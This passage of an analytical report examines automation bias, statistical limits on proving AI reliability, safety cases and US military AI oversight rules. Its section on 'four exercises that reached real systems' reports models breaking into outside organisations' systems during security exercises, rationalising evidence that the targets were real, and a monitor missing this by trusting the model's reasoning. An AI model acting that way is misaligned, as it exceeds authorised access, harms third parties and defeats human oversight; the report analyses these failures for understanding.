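On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six false instructions. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust doesn't explain their errors.

The aid improved overall performance, which matters as much as the errors. But students with the aid scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone, 88 out of 100, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges and could have corrected all of its mistakes.

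### Friend or enemy aircraft?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the same question with a military task and a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

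People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These rates include switches to correct advice, so they measure how willing people were to be influenced, not how often they were wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where a careful look could give the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Only about half of the easier-image trials contained wrong advice. In that half, cadets switched in about 8% of trials and the public in about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

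Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that undue distrust is more common than undue trust. The 45% figure probably exaggerates the distrust. Their analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as there were easy trials with AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they had the right answer from the start and kept it after the AI agreed.

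The West Point result is the most encouraging evidence for armed forces that rely on human approval. But it comes from a 12-minute survey in which the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer working through a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first.

People who decide before hearing a machine's advice can still be swayed by it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two simulations identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the stakes seriously.

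### Do experts resist better?

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from students and paid online volunteers, who have little reason to check anything. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their work. Where researchers found bias in such experts, it was much weaker.

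An experiment on radiologists suggests that requiring human approval does not guarantee human control. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced specialists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

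A milder form of the problem occurs in control rooms. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested AI support for people running a simulated industrial process. The support improved their performance and reduced their mental workload, but they could become less aware of what the process was doing as they came to depend on the AI's guidance.

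### A thousand recommendations a day

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations a day, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation, about the time that some Israeli officers described for Lavender, needs just over five and a half hours to review them all. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, 50 wrong recommendations go forward every day.

The table shows invented pairings of time and catch rate, assuming that one person can do six hours of careful review in a shift.

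| Time for each | Errors caught | Hours of review a day | Reviewers | Errors approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 25% | 5.6 | 1 | 75 |
| 20 seconds | 50% | 5.6 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 minutes | 80% | 33 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 95% | 167 | 28 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 167 | 28 | 50 |

The last row describes reviewers who have plenty of time but can see only the software's own summary. Giving reviewers more time is worthwhile only if they can use it to consult another source.

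The catch rate in *Transparent systems, opaque results* was below one-half. Participants received automated advice on which way to manoeuvre, and followed it 75% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, reviewers would approve 57 of the day's 100 wrong recommendations and reject about 220 of the 900 correct ones. Errors would make up about 8% of the approved recommendations, compared with 10% before review.

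Better software helps even if it makes reviewers less alert. If the software made only ten errors a day and the reviewer caught only a quarter of them, seven or eight would get through instead of 50.

### From adviser to default

Control can move to a machine gradually. A tool begins by making suggestions. Staff find that it is usually right and start to accept its suggestions unless something looks odd. Eventually someone configures the tool to act unless a person objects in time.

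The clearest complete case is in civil aviation. Since the 1990s airliners have carried a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2002, over southern Germany, TCAS instructed a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller ordered them to descend. They descended and hit another aircraft, and 71 people died. International rules then required pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, and Airbus later introduced an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre unless the pilots disconnect it. This transfer of control very probably saves lives. The task is narrow, engineers can test the system thoroughly, and regulators approved the steps openly.

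Power grids are at an earlier stage. Operators used to devise their own remedies for an overloaded grid. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), one transmission company's control room now has GridOptions, one of the first AI tools of its kind in use, which gives operators a set of plans. The operators still choose and act. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) points out that renewable energy is adding to the strain on operators. The pressure to automate more of their decisions is therefore likely to grow.

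In Ukraine, the pressure to automate comes from casualties. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief with the same title as the wargame study, reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately to make the drones fully autonomous. The article argues that human approval is already a formality in some places because there are more targets than anyone can review, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

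The middle stage, in which staff accept proposals by habit, is hard to document because nobody has to authorise it. A log of how often people overrule the software would help, but a fall in overrides from 20% to 1% could mean either that the software had improved or that people had stopped checking. To find out which, an organisation would have to ask someone to judge a sample of old cases without seeing what the software recommended.

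### Compared with what?

People also make mistakes without AI, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so a list of errors by people using AI proves little by itself. A fair comparison would include people alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

In Skitka's data, users gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. The aid was therefore worth having as long as an error it caused did less than 1.8 times as much harm as one it prevented. If people had behaved the same way with an aid that was wrong more than about 20% of the time, they would have done better without it.

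In war, missing a real target and listing a wrong one can have very different consequences. Software that finds 11 more launchers but also adds six wrong buildings to the list is not clearly an improvement. A fault in a shared program can also affect every headquarters that uses it on the same day, as can happen with identical controllers on a power grid.

If a person and a machine together do no better in tests than the machine alone, the person adds little except delay, which weakens the case for requiring human approval. However, the person may still be useful in situations the tests did not include, and somebody has to be accountable for the result.

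An approver without real influence can also become a scapegoat. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", because the human takes the blame when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a related dilemma for people who oversee drones. Software that blocks dangerous options can make the outcome safer, but if it leaves only one option, the person has not really made a choice.

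### What makes review work better

Training can help if it teaches people about automation bias. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it obeyed 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling them that they had to verify every message did not reliably improve results, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. Military education may have helped the cadets do well, but people who choose West Point may already differ from others. A short introductory course could even backfire if a little knowledge makes people more trusting, as Horowitz and Kahn found.

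Adding a second person did not help in the same experiment. Organisations that rely on several signatures face the same risk, because two people looking at the same screen may make the same mistake, or each may leave the checking to the other. Explanations do not reliably help either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who received more information about how the aid worked followed its wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for people who did not receive it, a difference that could be due to chance.

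Some evidence supports forced delay. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made some people wait for an AI's advice on a nutrition task and made others answer before seeing it. Designs like these reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but users liked them least. Soldiers and operators tend to find ways around safeguards they dislike.

Independent evidence has better support, provided that people see it. Skitka gave students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. When both sources were equally prominent and their reliability was stated, the students showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that people follow bad advice mainly because they never look at the other source. For a target list, this would mean putting a recent satellite photograph next to the recommendation,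 so that nobody has to open another program to find it.

Deliberate test errors can help reviewers catch rare mistakes. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A military version could add known false targets to the queue and show commanders what share of them reviewers catch, a figure that official assurances of a human in the loop leave out. It would need a very dependable way to remove the false targets before anyone could act on them.

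A limit on tempo makes the other measures possible. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that current oversight cannot keep up with machine speed, and that allied governments should agree which judgements stay human before they fully integrate AI systems. Review need not take an enormous staff. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, ten reviewers could have given every target ten minutes, and about 115 could have given each one two hours. An incoming missile leaves no time for such review, so in missile defence people can exercise control only in advance.

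## Can an AI system be shown to be reliable enough for such a role?

When a missile or a short circuit leaves no time for review, people must decide in advance whether to trust the machine, so they need to know how often it will fail. They can run it many times and count the failures if those failures are common and do little harm. But for critical decisions, the tolerable failure rate is very low, and nobody can wait for real failures to accumulate.

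### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

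Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, because a system that fails one time in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The last column of the table assumes 340 trials a day, roughly the average number of targets the United States struck daily in its Iran campaign.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 340 trials a day |
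|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 24 years |

A single failure during testing raises the last requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million. An error rate that sounds low may still be too high. At one error in 1,000, a campaign against 13,000 targets would hit about 13 wrong ones.

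Nobody has shown that human officers err less than once in a million decisions either. Showing only that a machine errs less often than they do can take far fewer trials. If trained crews misidentify one aircraft in 50, about 150 trials without an error would be enough to show that a machine does better under the same conditions.

Engineers can also shorten the test by using Bayes' rule to combine its results with other evidence. Suppose they have studied a design and are 90% sure that it practically never fails, but fear that if they are wrong, it fails once in 10,000 trials. After 30,000 clean trials, their doubt drops from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the failure rate they fear is two in a million, the same trials reduce their doubt only to 9.5%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of self-driving cars, also concludes that testing alone cannot establish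 extremely high reliability, and that the other evidence would have to justify very strong confidence before the tests began. It finds that the method can give enough confidence for less extreme requirements.

### Tests that repeat each other

Independent trials are hard to create. A developer might generate three million simulated engagements from 1,000 basic scenarios by changing the weather and the time of day. If software that passes one version of a scenario nearly always passes the others, the test provides only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as one in 333 instead of one in a million.

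In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out how much an assessor can claim about software's reliability when the tests may be related, using the example of a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They found that assuming the tests are independent can make the assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests.

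*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same researchers, reports that in some situations a test record with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few. A likely reason is that tests that kept repeating one easy case would also produce no failures. The paper also reports that an assessor needs a certain level of confidence before testing starts, or good results will eventually reduce that confidence.

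### Why war and grid emergencies are hard to rehearse

The rule of three also requires trials that resemble real use, and nuclear warning offers few. In 1979 American command posts held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. At that pace, showing that software misjudges fewer than one such case in 1,000 would take 38 years without a mistake. The record contains no real attacks, so it puts no upper limit on how often the software would miss one.

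An enemy can make a system fail more often by looking for its weaknesses. If one camouflage pattern in 10,000 fools a target recognition system, random tests will show a failure rate of about 0.01%. An enemy who discovers that pattern will paint it on every vehicle, and the system may then fail almost every time. Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of.

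Grid emergencies usually involve no adversary, but they can still be new. A controller trained on European blackouts from before April 2025 would have had no example of one caused by runaway voltage. Simulators can supply some missing cases, but they include only the physics and equipment behaviour that their designers put in. A simulator built before the blackout in Spain is very unlikely to have included the disconnections that investigators could not explain even afterwards.

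After software is retrained, earlier trials without failures are evidence of its reliability only if there is good reason to think the new version behaves like the old one.

### Proofs and safety cases

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a requirement for every possible input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Suppose a controller calculates its output as 3a − 2b, where the measurements a and b always lie between 0 and 1. The output must then lie between −2 and 3, so an engineer who needs it to stay below 4 has proof that it will.

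Researchers have proved properties of this kind for small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction. For large networks, the calculation becomes too slow or its bounds too loose to be useful. A harder obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must do. Engineers can write "never exceed 3" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a school. At best, a proof about an image recogniser might show that slightly changing the brightness of a particular photograph would not alter the answer, which could still be wrong.

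A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the conclusion into claims and supports each with evidence such as tests, proofs, operating records and expert judgement. It can therefore cover a learned system that nobody can verify mathematically, but the conclusion can be no more certain than the weakest claim it depends on. If eight independent claims must all be true and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only 66% certain.

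Somebody also has to argue that the list of dangers is complete, which is an especially awkward claim to defend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own AI models, is laid out much like a safety case. One of the eight main claims in its chapter on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals or methods its makers did not intend, is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. One limitation the chapter lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

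### Four exercises that reached real systems

Unlike an image classifier, which can only output a wrong label, a general-purpose model can take hundreds of steps towards a goal, and some of those steps may be unintended. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed evidence of this. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. In September it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

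In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The company then reran parts of the first three incidents with altered evidence to see what would have changed the models' behaviour.

| Model | What it did | What the reruns showed |
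|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real | Clearer evidence made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Investigated, wrongly concluded that it had a replica of the internet, and stopped when it noticed the mistake | In most reruns it continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |
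| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says the models' behaviour also contributed, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack a computer system. This is less reassuring for armed forces, since some of their systems will be ordered to attack and will need to distinguish exercises from operations and permitted targets from forbidden ones.

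An AI system can have a low average failure rate because the conditions in which it often fails rarely arise. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity, and found no other case as severe as the four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Yet when the company recreated the conditions of the worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

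Tests before release had given no warning, and none had combined conflicting signs of whether a situation was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The company released the version trained without those exercises because staff found it more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake.

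One of the company's monitoring systems would probably have missed the worst incident too. This monitor reads a model's actions and written reasoning afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A safety case that counted the model's good judgement and the monitor as separate protections would have overestimated how much protection they provided together, much as a shared program can undermine two independent missile sensors. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably.

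Unauthorised actions can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Random errors or a consistent fault?

Asking a model the same question twice will expose many random errors, but not a consistent fault, which gives the same wrong answer both times. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) discusses a paper by Anthropic researchers, who found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne accepts the measurements but objects that they require questions with known correct answers, which many real decisions lack. The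 2026 incidents fit neither description neatly, because the models kept to the assigned goal but repeatedly excused harmful ways of reaching it.

Anthropic has warned that safety scores can change with the order of the answer options or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The crisis simulations had a similar weakness.

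### Safe because it is weak?

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on evidence that the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

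The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited weakens with each new generation of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had much wider access to company data and again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

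The argument also applies poorly to military and energy uses. A model too weak to seize control of a missile battery or a substation could still do great harm if the owners connect it to one. The danger then depends on the authority they give it and on how it behaves, and METR found the evidence about behaviour to be the weaker part of the argument.

### Where narrow systems avoid the problem

Many engineers would reply that running a battery does not require a general-purpose model. A narrow system takes a few defined inputs and can choose only from a short list of actions, and fixed rules can limit it further. For example, if a learned program controls a battery, a simple device can prevent the battery from changing its output by more than 10 megawatts. Engineers can test or prove that the device works without understanding the program, and the grid can absorb the largest change the device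 allows.

This reply is strong where mistakes are small and quickly visible and a safe fallback exists. Battery control, automatic switching of the coils that hold down voltage, and cooling in buildings can all meet those conditions. Such systems also make many decisions a day in similar circumstances, so useful evidence builds up quickly. But the limits have to cover all the batteries running the same software as a group, not just each one separately.

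A narrow AI system can still behave badly within its limits. A grid agent trained by trial and error might learn to relieve overloaded lines by cutting off a town, if its score counted overloaded lines but ignored customers without power. Designers can correct the score once they notice the problem, and they can remove the option from the agent's list of possible actions.

The reply is weakest for identifying targets. A program that labels an object "launcher" or "not a launcher" has only two possible outputs, but its input comes from a battlefield where the enemy is trying to deceive it. Fixed limits can restrict its weapon to a set area and time, which works well over open sea but poorly in a town. The Patriot missile system was narrow and followed written rules, but it still mistook a British aircraft for a missile. Early warning is also a narrow task, but a system built for it has no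 real attacks to learn from.

The reply also does not cover general-purpose models, which the Pentagon wants to field within 30 days of their public release. At 340 realistic trials a day, testers could run about 10,000 in that time. If the model passed every trial, the results would rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 3,400, but testing would have to start over with the next model.

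## What oversight applies to US military AI, and does it work?

The United States has detailed rules for weapons that choose their own targets and much looser ones for software that helps people choose targets. The most important text is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by early December.

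### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's autonomous weapons policy requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase still has no clear definition.

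The surrounding rules make it somewhat more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

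Most of these rules concern the weapon's design and the decision to use it, and few concern individual attacks. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm over a stretch of desert for an hour to attack any tank it finds. She could satisfy the directive if she understands how the drones recognise tanks and has good reason to think only enemy tanks are there, even though nobody approves the individual attacks.

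The directive's 2023 text therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Yet in June a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that, according to the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But a Patriot crew in auto-fire mode is on the loop at best.

It also sets no maximum failure rate. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which by definition does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. A Pentagon under secretary must oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds. This leaves officials to decide how many failure-free trials are enough, and they may decide differently for each weapon.

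### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

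The table applies the rules to some typical systems.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised air defence that protects a staffed base from a missile salvo | No | Exempt as local defence against equipment |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from attack drones | No | Exempt for the same reason |
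| Device that jams enemy radars by itself | No | Exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drone swarm that searches an area and picks its own targets | Yes | Autonomous |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only equipment |
| Software that draws up a target list | No | The directive doesn't apply |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The exemption for air defence is reasonable, given how little time these systems have to respond. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were air-defence weapons of roughly this kind. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment doesn't remove the danger, because the software may fire on a crewed aircraft that it misclassifies as a missile.

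The military service that wants a weapon normally decides whether to submit it for review, and a working group of specialists advises only if asked. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. In doubtful cases, such as drones hunting a tank formation that has scattered, the service can choose the classification that avoids review.

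An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change "substantially". An engineer can list the changes to a weapon that follows written rules, but it is harder to judge whether a retrained image recogniser has changed substantially, because a small amount of new data can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to test. The directive does require testers to check that updates have not weakened critical safety features.

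In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part. The waiver clause doesn't mention a time limit or a report to Congress. The waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review. But most of the directive is department policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board that Defense Secretary Hegseth created in January could apparently waive those requirements too.

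Outsiders can hardly tell how strict the review is, or even whether it has ever rejected a weapon. When asked which weapons had gone through it, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on any particular system.

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it excludes most decision-support systems. The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to a location that people had approved, and Maven, which recommended the site, is not a weapon under the directive. The directive therefore did not require senior officials to examine how Maven handled outdated records.

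CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the most influential part of the process under review, but the Pentagon would have to decide where the chain begins, since a program that sorts satellite images for a targeting team may do the same for a weather office. Three senior officials couldn't study every such program, so most would need a lighter review.

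For now, decision support comes under the Pentagon's Responsible AI policy. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, one of which is that people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. A 2021 memo turned them into six "tenets", and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. None of this binds a project as firmly as the directive does. In the NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, carried by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who led a government audit of the effort, describes the tenets as "a memo" and not a department instruction.

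### The audit of October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October. The report assesses how the Pentagon puts Responsible AI into practice. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

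The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one project each. Some projects identified targets automatically, and others processed surveillance data or supported tactical decisions.

| Subject | Result for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 offices had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 officials said there were none |
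| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

In the first row, the six offices that have found risks may be doing their job. The four that have found none are arguably more worrying, although some of the projects were still at an early stage. The third row is the clearest sign of trouble, because a system that passed its tests may get worse in use, and an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it has not planned for this.

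GAO did not pick the ten projects at random, and it warns that the results don't represent the whole department. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for firm conclusions, because three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's order to become "AI-first", so it cannot show how that order affected oversight.

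Evidence about the central office is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation of their parent office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 it has been under the research and engineering branch.

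Three people cannot examine 378 projects, but the 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the armed services and agencies. The centre's job is to write guidance and provide help, and the auditors found that this help was lacking. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said that collaboration would have eased problems they ran into during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports, for example, that the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools that worked on classified networks, and that the Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

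In April 2026, four years into the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a hearing in 2025 that the Pentagon had plenty of principles but often left it unclear who was responsible for what.

GAO recommended a written charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Agreement alone is weak evidence that it will act. In an earlier report, GAO asked for a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, and in 2024 the Pentagon responded with a plan to finish part of that work by September 2026. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further, and the recommendation was still open in 2026.

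The audit shows that the advisory system is understaffed and unfinished. The auditors asked officials about procedures but did not test the software, so the audit doesn't show that any of the ten projects is unsafe.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09 is part of a broader text that he signed on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments with a national security role, and rests on four "pillars":

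| Pillar | Main instruction |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Remove "unnecessary barriers" and give staff the most advanced models without delay |
| Adaptation | Use commercial or open-source AI where possible, and customise it or build it in-house where necessary |
| Assurance | Make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously |
| Accountability | Keep commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting the law and civil liberties |

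The third pillar covers all AI that these agencies adopt, including the decision support that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Its requirements depend on how its terms are defined. Reliability has an ordinary engineering definition, a system's ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A separate definition of robustness covers conditions outside those the system was built for, but neither definition sets a numerical threshold.

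Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't specify when correction must be possible. If software schedules repairs, correcting it the next day is soon enough, but nobody can correct a strike after the missile has landed. Directive 3000.09's definition of supervised weapons is stricter, requiring that an operator be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

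The public text mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Its instructions refer instead to the "chain of command", the line of people with authority over a mission. This wording does more to hold people accountable for the AI than to keep them in control of it. A classified annex may contain more about oversight.

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum. The earlier memorandum also promoted military AI, but it required a framework for governing AI and managing its risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI*. The White House said the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", as quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious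 governance to speed.

The privacy group EPIC goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The title is half right, because NSPM-11 cancelled the old memorandum and its guidance immediately but also ordered new safeguards. Officials had 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a strategy for managing risk. If those documents are strong, the main loss will have been a few months without either set of rules. Some of the testing methods may stay secret, which would make their strength hard to judge.

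### The update that has not appeared

The 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September 2026. Three months later, the Pentagon had published no update, and there was no public sign of whether it had finished one. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available to the public. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

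NSPM-11 gives few clues about what the updated directive will contain. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the four pillars. The Pentagon could keep the senior review or treat it as one of the unnecessary barriers. It must also now review the directive every year. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, which is a good argument for annual reviews. But the Pentagon can also use each review to loosen the rules without asking Congress.

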